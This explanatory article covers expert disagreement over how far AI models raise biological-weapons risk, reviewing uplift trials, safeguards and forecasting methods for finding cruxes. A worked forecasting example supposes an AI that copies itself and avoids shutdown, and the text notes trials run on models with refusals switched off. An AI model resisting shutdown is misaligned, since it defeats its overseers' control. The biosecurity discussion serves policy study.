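# Adversarial collaboration and the search for cruxes in expert disputes over AI uplift

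## What do experts disagree about when they disagree about AI uplift?

AI uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI model than with other resources such as the internet. The term could apply to any skill, but researchers and policymakers mostly use it for harmful ones, especially making biological weapons. The models are mainly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Their training data include scientific papers and textbooks, so they can produce answers about virology.

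Experts have argued since at least 2023 about how large AI uplift is and whether it makes a deadly attack more likely. Some researchers have tried to make progress through adversarial collaborations, joint projects in which people who disagree decide beforehand what test or evidence should shift each person's view. This requires finding cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's view on the larger dispute. Cruxes are hard to find here, partly because people who seem to be arguing about one thing are often arguing about several.

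### Measuring uplift

Suppose a thousand people attempt a difficult laboratory procedure. One would succeed with no help, 20 with the internet, and 50 with the internet plus an AI model. The model group's result is a fifty-fold improvement over no help, but only a two-and-a-half-fold improvement over the internet alone. The second figure is the one that bears on risk, since people who plan harm already have the internet. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024), a sceptical review of the research, criticises an early exercise for lacking this comparison. In 2023, students without scientific training questioned chatbots about planning a biological attack. The organisers concluded that models would make pandemic agents widely accessible, but nobody had checked what similar students could find with the internet alone.

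Even with the right comparison, the same result can look large or small depending on whether it is measured as a ratio or a difference. If a model raises success on a hard procedure from 20 in a thousand to 50, the success rate is 2.5 times as high, but the increase is 3 percentage points. If it raises success on an easier procedure from 60 per cent to 75, the rate is 1.25 times as high, and the increase is 15 points. The model therefore helps more with the hard procedure by ratio, but more with the easier one by difference.

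Both the difference and the ratio are valid measures. The difference is useful for estimating how many more people will succeed. If *N* people try, the expected number of extra successes is *N* × (rate with the model − rate with the internet). The ratio is more useful to someone who already has an estimate of the risk and wants to update it. If the yearly chance of an attack was 1 in 1,000, and the model changes nothing except success at the hard procedure, the chance becomes about 2.5 in 1,000. A sceptic who cites an increase of "three points" and a worried colleague who cites "two and a half times" may not notice that they are describing the same result.

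The most direct way to get such numbers is a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people to groups by chance so that researchers can attribute a difference in results to the treatment, in this case access to a model. The participants are often novices, with no training in the laboratory work being tested. In some trials they work entirely at a computer, answering questions or writing plans. In others they work in a wet lab, where they handle biological material. The setting matters because of tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down, such as seeing from a slight change in appearance that a reaction is ready.

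No trial can go as far as a real attack, so researchers rely on forecasts for what trials can't test. They ask both specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments. A forecaster's baseline risk is the probability they give to the harmful event before assuming any condition, and a conditional forecast is the probability they give if they assume something else turns out to be true. In another hypothetical case, a virologist might put the yearly chance of a man-made epidemic at 1 in 500, but at 1 in 200 if they assume that models match experts at fixing failed experiments.

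### Two positions

People who worry about uplift argue that expertise used to be scarce and that models now supply it. Working with dangerous pathogens took years of specialised training, and AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* says such barriers kept the chances of misuse low. On this view, the internet didn't remove them because it is full of contradictory advice and can't help someone whose experiment has just failed, but a good enough model can point to the reliable source and help with the failure. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that the company's Claude models went within a year from scoring below world-class experts to comfortably above them on a test of virology troubleshooting. It adds that laboratory supplies have become cheaper and more standardised, so materials are less of an obstacle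 than they were.

Brent and McKelvey (2025) hold a strong form of this position in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, concluding that models can already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. They think safety assessments create a false sense of security by relying too heavily on tacit knowledge and on poor benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Three models from 2024 gave them what they judged to be accurate guidance through a demanding virology task.

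The opposing position is that a lack of knowledge, at least the kind that can be written down, was never the main obstacle. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* points out that since the 1980s analysts have warned that one new biotechnology after another would let untrained people build weapons. The history of actual programmes suggests otherwise. A Soviet plant that received extensive protocols and samples for an anthrax weapon still took five years to produce it, and needed help from scientists at the institute that had designed it. Turning a dangerous agent into a weapon also takes several further stages, each of which needs its own specialists and can fail in its own ways, and a programme has to do this work in secret, which makes learning harder. People who read the history this way think a chatbot only adds to the many written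 instructions that already existed.

Terrorists have rarely used biological weapons, but this doesn't favour the sceptics, because both sides would have predicted it. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) cites a database with only 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, and a median death toll of zero. Sceptics attribute the rarity to the difficulty of building and running a weapons programme. The worried side attributes it to a shortage of expertise, which they think AI models are now ending.

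Both positions can be true. Models could give expert knowledge to anyone who asks, and attacks could stay as rare as before because something else prevents them. That may be why people in the field often sound closer to agreement than their conclusions are. *What are experts in biosecurity worried about?*, a series by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, contains anonymous answers from more than a dozen biosecurity specialists. They generally agreed that AI brings new risks but differed over how big and how near those risks are. One thought the time available for solving the major technical problems had "collapsed", while another said of AI, "We're in the hype part of that cycle now."

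### The trials of January 2024

The first trials to compare models with the internet came out in January 2024. At RAND, an American research institute, Mouton and colleagues asked 12 teams of three researchers to play malicious groups planning a biological attack. Four teams had only the internet, and eight also had one of two unnamed models from the summer of 2023. The teams had seven weeks and up to 80 hours of work per member. Specialists in biology and security then scored the plans for feasibility on a 9-point scale. Plans from the teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average, but if models made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). No team produced a satisfactory plan. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), published on 31 January, reported a trial with 100 people,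 half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. Each worked alone on five written tasks, with either the internet or the internet plus GPT-4. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher out of 10 for accuracy, and students 0.25 points higher, but neither gain was statistically significant. Sceptics now had two trials without significant uplift, and Peppin and colleagues cited both. Worried readers could reply that accuracy in the OpenAI trial had risen on almost every task, and that both research teams expected models to improve.

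### Capability, consequences and evidence

Much of the disagreement over these trials comes from people answering different questions. They may be asking what models can do, what effects that ability would have in the world, or which evidence should count. People who agree on one of these questions can still disagree on the others.

The dispute over what models can do is the easiest of these to test, but the answer depends on the version tested and goes out of date quickly. One of RAND's two models refused so many detailed questions that the teams using it went back to searching the internet. Their scores therefore reflect a chatbot with its safeguards on, and reveal less about what the model could have provided without them. OpenAI gave its expert participants a version of GPT-4 that didn't refuse, and listed this among the possible reasons why its conclusions differed from RAND's. Experts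 also dispute how far a novice can rely on what a model produces. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that people without training can't spot the errors in a model's instructions. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that models in a 2025 wet-lab trial often gave novices wrong advice, although models from 2026 do better.

Two people can agree about all of this and still disagree about the consequences. Suppose both accept the invented figures from earlier, 2 per cent success with the internet and 5 per cent with a model. One thinks the procedure is the last serious barrier and that many people would try to cross it. The other thinks almost nobody would try, and that several harder barriers come afterwards. Their estimates of the danger could differ a hundredfold without any disagreement about AI. The University of Cambridge's *Understanding AI-enabled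 biological threats* says that a model's usefulness depends on the stage of the work and its users' existing skills, and describes the move from design to physical testing as a major bottleneck. OpenAI's researchers came to a related view during their own trial. Dangerous information was easier to find online than they had expected, yet bioterrorism is still rare, so they suspected that a lack of laboratory access and expertise holds people back more than a lack of information.

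Conditional forecasts can help identify what two experts disagree about. Both experts assume that models have reached a specified level of skill, then estimate the probability of an epidemic. If their estimates are now roughly the same, they had been disagreeing about models. If the gap is as wide as before, it must come from their beliefs about attackers, laboratories or the spread of disease, and another test of a chatbot won't do much to close it.

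Experts also disagree about how to interpret evidence. People who accepted every number in the OpenAI trial still disagreed about the result. The company compared its groups on several measures for each of five tasks, separately for experts and students. The more comparisons researchers make, the more likely one is to look significant by chance, so they usually require stronger evidence for each. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the significance threshold by the number of comparisons, so 50 comparisons would lower it from p = 0.05 to p = 0.001. OpenAI applied this correction and found nothing significant. It added in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had looked only at total accuracy, because a single comparison needs no correction. Critics objected to the correction, as Walsh (2024) recounted in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Walsh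 thought neither trial was conclusive. The same differences could have reached significance with many more participants, and both trials tested plans or information, not the ability to make anything.

RAND's result deserves similar caution. The trial had only 12 teams, and their members' skills probably mattered more than their tools, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect in either direction. It is therefore weak evidence about whether the models helped.

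Experts disagree partly about which mistake is worse. Standard statistical methods mainly guard against false positives, or detecting effects that aren't there. OpenAI argued that for a warning system, a false negative could be much worse. Peppin and colleagues put the burden of proof on those who claim there is a threat, quoting Carl Sagan's maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. They want studies that follow the whole chain from information to physical harm before policymakers base policy on the threat. Such studies are slow, and models change in the meantime. In discussions summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), experts said that testing already lags behind what models can do, and that biology is hard to measure anyway, partly because of tacit knowledge. By the time a careful trial is published, the models it tested may be outdated, and readers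 can then argue about whether its results still apply.

### Releases and safeguards

Developers have to decide on safeguards and releases before experts settle these disputes. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections against help with biological and other weapons because it could no longer confidently rule out uplift for people with a basic scientific education. It described the step as precautionary, a much weaker claim than that it had found dangerous uplift. OpenAI classed its ChatGPT Agent as "High" in biological capability on similar grounds, according to *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* rejects waiting for a biological incident before deciding how strong safeguards should be. By November 2026, Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models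 so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

If the sceptics are right, precautions like these do harm. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley warns that exaggerated threats lead to restrictions on useful medical and industrial work and to expensive programmes that achieve little, citing several American biosecurity projects after the attacks of 11 September 2001. On this view, export controls and inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention would be a better use of effort, because they disrupt the slow work of gathering expertise and fitting the parts of a weapons programme together. Someone who thinks that models can now supply the missing expertise will find those measures too indirect and want filters on the models themselves.

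Forecasts also depend on decisions about safeguards. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that whether anyone can misuse a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. Amodei runs Anthropic and has a stake in the matter, but the point applies to anyone who estimates the risk. A forecaster who expects effective filters and one who expects none may give very different probabilities for the same model, and unless someone asks about their assumptions, they will seem to disagree about biology.

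## What is an adversarial collaboration, and how often does it change minds?

In an adversarial collaboration, experts who disagree choose a study's tasks, participants and measures together, before anyone has seen the data. If a sceptic and a worried expert each designed their own uplift trial, they would probably make different choices, and each could then dismiss the other's result. Psychologists developed the method for their own disputes, so most of the evidence on how well it works comes from psychology.

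### Origins

In the 1980s the psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez kept getting conflicting results on whether people work harder towards a goal they helped set. Latham's studies suggested that taking part made little difference, while Erez's suggested that it made a lot. In 1988 they and Edwin Locke, who acted as mediator, published four experiments that Latham and Erez had designed together.

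SIOP's *It Was Science at Its Best*, a column from the American society for workplace psychology, describes the process. Erez and Latham reviewed each other's studies and then, with Locke present, listed the differences that might explain the conflict. Erez's participants, for instance, had discussed goals in groups of five or six and lived in Israel, while Latham's lived in North America. Latham's experimenters also thanked people and told them that the goal was difficult but attainable, whereas Erez's just gave them a score to reach. After the four experiments, both agreed that a goal assigned with some friendly persuasion works as well as one that people help to set. That favoured Latham, but it also suggested why Erez's results had differed, since the goals in Erez's studies had been assigned without persuasion. Some disagreements remained, and each of the three wrote a separate commentary.

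Thirteen years later, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001), in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, set out a protocol for what they called adversarial collaboration and presented the method as new. Locke wrote to tell them it wasn't, and they apologised in an *Erratum* (2001).

Daniel Kahneman, who named adversarial collaboration, made the general case for it in a 2003 article that Clark and Ferguson quote in *Adversarial Collaborations*. Scientists usually argue through a published critique, a reply and a rejoinder, and Kahneman complained that hardly anyone admits an error or learns anything this way. He wanted journal editors to require critics and their targets to try to explore their differences constructively. In a later lecture, *Adversarial Collaboration*, he added that critics tend to caricature a position, refute the weakest argument in the caricature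 and then claim to have destroyed the whole position.

### The steps

The collaborators begin by describing each other's views, a step that *Kahneman in Quotes and Reflections* lists among the method's principles. A good check is whether each side would accept the other's description of its view. This can reveal that two people have been using the same word differently. For example, one expert may use "uplift" to mean the difference between two success rates, while another means their ratio.

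They then agree on a test, which can take a long time. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity-of-the-right, symmetry thesis, or rigidity-of-extremes* (Bowes, Clark and colleagues, 2025) tested whether conservatives think more rigidly than liberals, whether both sides are equally rigid, or whether people at the extremes are the most rigid. The team included supporters of all three views. They listed 44 measures of rigidity that researchers had used, and the only one they all accepted was how far people change a belief when they see evidence. On that measure, with 6,181 participants, conservatives were more rigid than liberals by about a twentieth of a standard deviation, which is very little. The team concluded that broad claims of a strong link between ideology and rigidity were probably unwarranted. Earlier researchers could choose from the other 43 measures, some of which the team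 thought had political content built in.

Before collecting data, the participants write down what they expect. Under the 2001 protocol, they also say which results would change their minds, at least to some extent, and how they would interpret a result that went against them. An arbiter, a colleague whom both sides trust, keeps this record so that nobody can later misremember it, settles disagreements over design, and controls the data.

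Under the protocol, participants should accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose one more experiment after seeing the results. Everyone then signs a joint article. If they still disagree, they write separate discussions, and the arbiter holds them to a length agreed beforehand. If one side refuses to cooperate, the arbiter may publish with the other side and report what happened.

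### Linda the bank teller

The 2001 collaboration was about a puzzle in which participants read about Linda, a 31-year-old who is outspoken and very bright and was concerned with discrimination as a student. Most people judge it more probable that Linda is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. In general, P(*A* and *B*) can never exceed P(*A*). Psychologists call this mistake a conjunction effect. Kahneman and Amos Tversky had argued that people make it because they judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than a typical bank teller.

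Ralph Hertwig suspected that the effect came from the ambiguity of the word "and". An invitation to "friends and colleagues" includes people who are either, so some participants might have taken "bank tellers and feminists" to mean everyone in either group. On that reading, it is correct to give a higher number than for bank tellers alone. Hertwig proposed the clearer phrase "bank tellers and are feminists" and predicted that the effect would disappear, while Kahneman predicted that it would remain. Both expected it to disappear with "bank tellers who are feminists".

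Barbara Mellers served as arbiter and collected the data. Each group of students judged a different phrase, estimating how many of 100 women like Linda fitted it. A conjunction effect appears when the average estimate for a combined phrase is significantly higher than the average for "bank tellers".

| Phrase | Experiment 1 (one other item) | Experiment 2 (no other items) | Experiment 3 (five other items) |
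|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Bank tellers and feminists | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Bank tellers and are feminists | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |
| Bank tellers who are feminists | 34.6 | 23.1 | not tested |

In the first experiment each student also estimated the number of high school teachers. Kahneman was right about "and are", but both men were wrong about "who are". Hertwig suspected that this extra item was affecting the answers, so he removed it in his additional experiment. The effect then disappeared for both of his phrases, which Kahneman said completely surprised him. In his own additional experiment, Kahneman added five extra items and had students rank them all first, and the effect returned.

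They agreed that extra items lead people to compare, and that comparison makes the mistake more likely. This was not in dispute when the project began. Hertwig accepted that the ambiguity of "and" was only one factor, and Kahneman accepted that under some conditions people don't judge by resemblance. But in their separate discussions Kahneman wrote that the first and third experiments had conclusively rejected the ambiguity explanation, while Hertwig thought it too early to say that ambiguity played no role when people compare. A later replication, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021), supports Kahneman on this point. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues found the effect with Linda, but not with a second character, James, and found no support for ambiguity as its cause.

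### How often minds change

The best evidence comes from a survey by Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*. They searched for adversarial collaborations in spring 2022 and wrote to all 87 people involved in the 18 projects they found. Twenty-nine people from 13 projects answered, including three arbiters. About 34% reported that beliefs had changed, 24% reported that they hadn't, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated. For example, one person in the last group said the studies had shown when each side's intuition held.

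The 34% could include people who thought only their opponent had shifted, because the question was whether "either of you" had. Those who reported a change said either that both sides had moved about equally or that the opponent had moved towards them. Five people complained that their opponent hadn't moved enough. Nobody said that the results fitted the other side's view better than their own, and Isch and colleagues knew of no adversarial collaboration in which one side had openly admitted a thorough defeat.

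Even these figures probably make the method look more successful than it is. Nobody who had started a collaboration and given up replied to the survey, and many failed projects never become public. People who expect to lose may also refuse to collaborate. The survey therefore covers people who were willing to work with an opponent and finished, and it relies on their memories of what they used to believe. A better study would ask participants for their views before and after the collaboration.

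The results wouldn't have surprised Kahneman. About 40 years before his lecture, he and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, had tried to settle a disagreement about attention with a series of experiments. He would design a study and get her to agree that a certain result would contradict her theory. When he got the result he had predicted, she would explain within minutes why it was compatible with her theory. He did the same when she designed a test of his theory. He called this the "15 IQ point benefit". In his account, people reason forwards from a theory to its consequences before an experiment, so they struggle to see how their theory could survive a bad result. Once they have the result, they can reason backwards from it and find a small adjustment to the theory much more easily.

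An arbiter of several projects gave Isch and colleagues a kinder explanation, which was that nobody had entirely changed their mind because the results hadn't warranted it. This could well be true. Suppose a researcher is 80% sure of a theory (odds of 4 to 1) and then sees a result that is 1.5 times as likely if the rival theory is true. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, the odds fall to 4 ÷ 1.5, or about 2.7 to 1, so the researcher should now be 73% sure. An observer would see someone who lost the test and kept the theory. If the result had been ten times as likely under the rival theory, the researcher's confidence should have dropped to 29%, and keeping the theory would look stubborn. An arbiter can tell these cases apart only if participants write down in advance how likely they think each result is.

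The method has other benefits. Kahneman thought that researchers unknowingly design experiments that favour their own theories, and that an opponent corrects this by pushing for experiments that might contradict them. All three of his experimental collaborations produced messy results that both sides had partly failed to predict, and he came to think this was a good outcome. Most people in the survey rated their collaboration above their other publications, and 27 of the 29 would do it again, though nine of those had reservations. Onlookers can also learn from a collaboration whose participants don't change their minds, because they can see which side has to keep adjusting its theory.

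### Double crux

Before opponents can agree on a test, they have to find a question that matters to both of them. Double crux is a way of finding one in conversation. It comes from the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, and from the wider rationalist community, whose members discuss online how to think more accurately. *Double crux* (Sabien, 2017) describes it as a search for a second statement that both people's beliefs depend on and that they also disagree about.

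Suppose one person thinks that pupils should wear uniforms and another thinks they shouldn't. The first believes that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes, and would stop supporting uniforms if this were false. The second thinks it is false, but would support uniforms if it were true. They have found a double crux. They still disagree, but about a narrower question that they could investigate, and they agree on what the answer would mean for whether pupils should wear uniforms.

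The same search is harder with AI uplift. A worried expert might say, "I'd relax if novices with a model did no better in a wet lab than novices with the internet." A sceptic who thinks the real barriers come later, in production and secrecy, could reply that even a large improvement in the lab wouldn't change their mind. The lab result is a crux for only one of them. They might do better with a question about history, such as whether past groups failed to make biological weapons mainly because they lacked advice of the kind a model can give. Either answer would give one of them a reason to move towards the other's view.

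Few people's opinions depend on a single fact. Sabien allows for this, and suggests that someone with eight partial reasons, any five of which would be enough, should say so and carry on. There is little evidence for double crux, and most of it comes from the experience of people who teach it. A version in the organisation's handbook, Sabien's *Double Crux*, is labelled "Preliminary/tentative". The technique may help mainly by giving people a goal other than winning. Forecasters have since quantified the idea by asking how much the answer to a question would change someone's probability estimate.

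### AI as an assistant

Language models can now do some of this preparatory work. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, June 2026) reports a collaboration between two camps who disagreed about how people perceive crowds. People tend to overestimate the share of minority faces in a display, and the camps disputed whether they overestimate more when the group is also a minority where they live. Language models extracted each camp's claims, organised them to identify the central disagreements and drafted possible experiments. The researchers refined the drafts into two experiments and registered their plans in advance. People did overestimate more when the group was a minority in their own community, and the two camps' confidence in the main hypotheses converged after they saw the results.

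This is better evidence of changed minds than the survey offers, but it comes from one dispute. The researchers also didn't compare their method with an ordinary adversarial collaboration, so the camps might have converged without the models. They suggest that an AI tool can act as an impartial observer and make the process seem fairer. The tool might seem less impartial in a dispute about AI uplift, where it could come from a company whose products are under discussion.

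*Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences* (2026) replaces the human adversaries with language-model agents, each representing a theory. The system writes candidate models as programs and chooses the experiments that should be most informative. Its developers tested it in a simulation with three classic theories of how people sort things into categories. A system like this might help researchers choose between theories, but it can't show whether people who hold those theories would accept the result.

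### Collaboration and elicitation

In an adversarial collaboration in the strict sense, opponents design a test together and commit to it before they know the result. People sometimes use the term for any project that gathers opposed experts, but many of these projects are expert elicitations, in which the organisers write survey questions, the experts answer with estimates, often as probabilities, and the organisers compare them.

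An elicitation is quicker than an adversarial collaboration and can include many more people, some of whom would never agree to write a paper together. It can also record exact probabilities before and after new evidence, which most adversarial collaborations have not done. But experts can answer a question without agreeing that it is a good one, so someone who wrongly forecasts a trial's result can fairly say they never thought the trial measured anything important.

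There appears to be no published adversarial collaboration in the strict sense on AI and biological risk. None of the 17 papers that Isch and colleagues list is about AI or biosecurity, though they searched in 2022, before the argument over uplift had really started. The 2023 project on AI risk comes closer than a survey does, since sceptical and worried participants argued at length and looked for cruxes together, but they didn't run an experiment. The 2025 study of biological risk was an elicitation.

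A joint trial could have prevented some of the arguments over the early uplift studies. If opponents had agreed on one main measure beforehand, for example, they would have had no reason to argue over OpenAI's correction for multiple comparisons. They could also have decided whether to switch off the model's safeguards and how large an improvement would count as worrying.

There are practical reasons why nobody seems to have done this. Kahneman needed six or seven years to write one joint paper with Gary Klein, a psychologist who admired the expert intuition that Kahneman distrusted, and a language model goes out of date much sooner. Personal hostility is another obstacle. Ferguson, who has taken part in a couple of adversarial collaborations, thinks they work best between people who like each other and don't mind being wrong. He also asks why anyone would work with an opponent they consider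 morally wrong if the result might support a policy they think is wrong. This concern could deter both sides of the uplift dispute, since one side fears that a reassuring result would weaken safeguards and the other fears that an alarming result would restrict useful research.

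## How can one tell whether a question is a crux?

People looking for a double crux mostly judge by feel whether an answer would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has turned that judgement into a calculation, using two measures described in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024). Value of information (VOI) is how much one person expects to change their forecast on learning the answer to a question. Value of discrimination (VOD) is how much two people can expect their disagreement to shrink or grow once they both know the answer. FRI used both measures in a project on whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They also work for other forecasts, including those of biological attacks.

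### Value of information

Let U be the ultimate question and C a possible crux. A forecaster gives three probabilities: P(U), P(C), and P(U|C), which is the probability of U if C turns out to be true. The probability of U if C turns out to be false, P(U|not C), follows from these, because the two conditional forecasts must average out to P(U) once each is multiplied by the chance of its condition:

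P(U|not C) = (P(U) − P(C) × P(U|C)) ÷ (1 − P(C))

In FRI's example, Alice puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it will copy itself and avoid shutdown, and a 28% chance of catastrophe if that happens. Her chance of catastrophe if it doesn't happen must be (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) ÷ 0.65, or 15.7%.

The next step is to measure how big these changes are. FRI uses the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. With base-10 logarithms, a forecaster who gave 90% to the actual outcome scores −0.05, and one who gave it 10% scores −1. Scores closer to zero are better. Suppose a forecaster moves from probability *q* to probability *p* after learning something, and *p* is right. The expected improvement in their log score is

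D(*p*, *q*) = *p* × log(*p* ÷ *q*) + (1 − *p*) × log((1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *q*))

Statisticians call this the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is zero if the forecast doesn't change and grows as *p* moves away from *q*. VOI is the average of the two possible improvements, each multiplied by its probability:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

For Alice, the calculation goes as follows:

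- If C is true, she moves from 20% to 28%. D = 0.28 × log(1.4) + 0.72 × log(0.9) = 0.0080.
- If C is false, she moves from 20% to 15.7%. D = 0.157 × log(0.785) + 0.843 × log(1.054) = 0.0027.
- VOI = 0.35 × 0.0080 + 0.65 × 0.0027 = 0.0045.

A VOI of 0.0045 is hard to interpret on its own, so FRI compares it with the VOI of learning the answer to U itself, which is the most Alice could learn. She thinks there is a 20% chance that the answer would move her to 100%, an improvement of log(1 ÷ 0.20) = 0.699, and an 80% chance that it would move her to 0%, an improvement of log(1 ÷ 0.80) = 0.097. The weighted average is 0.217. Her crux's VOI is 2.08% of that, which FRI calls the percent of maximum. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) interprets this percentage as the share of a forecaster's uncertainty about U that the crux would remove. By this measure, even a question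 that would move Alice by 8 points in one direction or 4 in the other would leave nearly all of her uncertainty in place.

Rosenberg and colleagues chose logarithms partly because they think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%. The formula still gives the second change a D nearly nine times as large as the first. Dividing D by each forecaster's maximum reverses the order, with the first change at about 5% and the second at 0.8%. Comparisons between sceptics and worried people therefore depend heavily on the version of VOI used.

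### Why a sceptic's cruxes look weak

P(U) covers every way in which U could happen, including those in which C happens too. So P(C) × P(U|C) can't be larger than P(U), which puts a ceiling on the probability of any alarming crux:

P(C) ≤ P(U) ÷ P(U|C)

Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a sceptic who gives an existential catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't coherently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate above 1%, because 0.1 ÷ 1 is a tenth. Even 10% is possible only if the estimate would drop to zero in every other case. A sceptic who would never rule out catastrophe entirely has to give a lower figure.

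Raw VOI makes sceptics look even harder to move. For someone who puts U at 0.1%, learning the answer to U has a VOI of only 0.0034, less than the 0.0045 Alice gets from one fairly modest crux. Such a person is already almost certain, so even perfect information will probably just confirm what they think. Weak cruxes are therefore poor evidence that a sceptic is being stubborn.

The same limit can reveal inconsistent forecasts. The survey by McCaslin and colleagues prompted people to revise their answers if P(C) × P(U|C) exceeded P(U).

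Biological risk gives a good illustration. Suppose a forecaster puts the baseline risk of a man-made epidemic at 0.3%, and would move to 1.5% if AI models reached a certain capability. These two numbers are group medians from the 2025 forecasting study on biological risk. The forecaster can give the capability a probability of at most 0.3 ÷ 1.5, or 20%. If they think it has a 40% chance, then their baseline should be at least 0.6%, and they need to change one of the three numbers. Below the ceiling, the strength of the crux depends on how likely they think the capability is. The probabilities in the first column here are assumptions:

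| Probability of the capability | Forecast if models don't reach it | VOI as percent of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.29% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 0.17% | 7.5% |
| 20% | 0% | 24% |

The same fivefold increase in risk can make a question a very weak crux or a very strong one. At 10%, the crux removes a larger share of this forecaster's uncertainty than Alice's crux removes of hers, although its raw value of information is only about a seventh as large.

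Possibly nobody in the study holds this combination of views, because the median baseline and the median conditional forecast may come from different people. In FRI's figures for one question about dangerous AI capabilities, the worried group's median forecast of catastrophe was 20% if the answer was yes, 12% if it was no, and 25% with no condition. No one person could coherently give all three forecasts. FRI avoids this problem by calculating VOI for each participant before taking the median.

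### Red flags

VOI multiplies each change of mind by its probability, so an event that would greatly change someone's mind scores close to zero if they are confident it won't happen. FRI calls events like this red flags. One of its questions was whether AI would cause two disasters by 2030, the second within three years of the first. The first had to kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage, and the second at least 100,000 people or $10 billion. A terrorist attack would count if AI had made the weapon much more dangerous than it would otherwise have been. The median sceptic would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1.3% after two such disasters, but gave them only about a 0.2% chance.

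There are also green flags, which would make people less worried. If most people who had thought carefully about how to keep AI systems pursuing their developers' goals agreed on a solution in principle, the median worried participant's estimate would fall from 25% to 2%. They gave such agreement a 5% chance.

Red flags are poor cruxes in FRI's sense, but they may be more useful to a government than the questions with the highest VOI. A sceptic who has said in advance what would alarm them will find it harder to explain the event away if it happens. Red flags also give the two sides something to bet on. Rosenberg and colleagues recalculated VOI using one side's changes of mind and the other side's probabilities for the crux, to estimate how much each side expects the other to learn. If worried people think a sceptic's red flag is fairly likely, they should expect that sceptic to be surprised.

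### Value of discrimination

A question can be informative for two people separately and still do nothing to bring them together. VOD measures their disagreement before and after they learn the answer. If one person gives U a probability *a* and the other gives it *b*, FRI defines their disagreement as what each would gain in log score by adopting the other's view if the other were right:

G(*a*, *b*) = D(*a*, *b*) + D(*b*, *a*)

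Their disagreement after learning the answer depends on whether C is true, and they may not agree on how likely that is. FRI uses a compromise probability, *w*, which it finds by converting each person's P(C) into odds, multiplying the two and taking the square root. With *a*₁ and *b*₁ for their forecasts if C is true, and *a*₀ and *b*₀ for their forecasts if it is false,

VOD = G(*a*, *b*) − [*w* × G(*a*₁, *b*₁) + (1 − *w*) × G(*a*₀, *b*₀)]

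Dividing VOD by G(*a*, *b*) gives the share of the original disagreement that the two people can expect to settle.

In FRI's example, Alice currently gives an existential catastrophe a 1% chance and Bob gives it 40%. Almost all of this gap comes from their disagreement over whether AI will cause "transformative" economic growth by 2030, which Alice thinks has a 1% chance and Bob 44%. Both would put the risk of catastrophe at 90% if that growth occurred. If it didn't, Alice would put the risk at about 0.1% and Bob at about 0.7%.

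Alice and Bob's disagreement starts at 0.710. It falls to zero if the growth happens and to 0.005 if it doesn't. Alice's odds on the growth are 1 to 99 and Bob's are 44 to 56, which makes the compromise probability about 8%. Their expected disagreement afterwards is therefore 0.92 × 0.005, or a little under 0.005, so answering the question would settle 99.3% of their dispute. It would settle so much because they already agree about what each answer would mean.

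A question with a positive VOD is a convergent crux, and one with a negative VOD is a divergent crux, whose answer should leave people further apart. To see how both can arise, suppose a worried expert gives a man-made epidemic a 10% chance over some period and a sceptic gives it 1%. For each of two questions, the worried expert puts the chance of "yes" at 40% and the sceptic puts it at 10%, so the compromise is 21%. The gaps here are in percentage points, which are easier to follow than logarithms and lead to the same verdicts in this example.

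| Question | Forecasts if yes (worried, sceptic) | Forecasts if no (worried, sceptic) | Gap now | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will models be able to guide novices through a hard procedure? | 16%, 1.9% | 6%, 0.9% | 9 | 7.0 |
| Will developers have filters that reliably stop misuse? | 4%, 1% | 14%, 1% | 9 | 10.9 |

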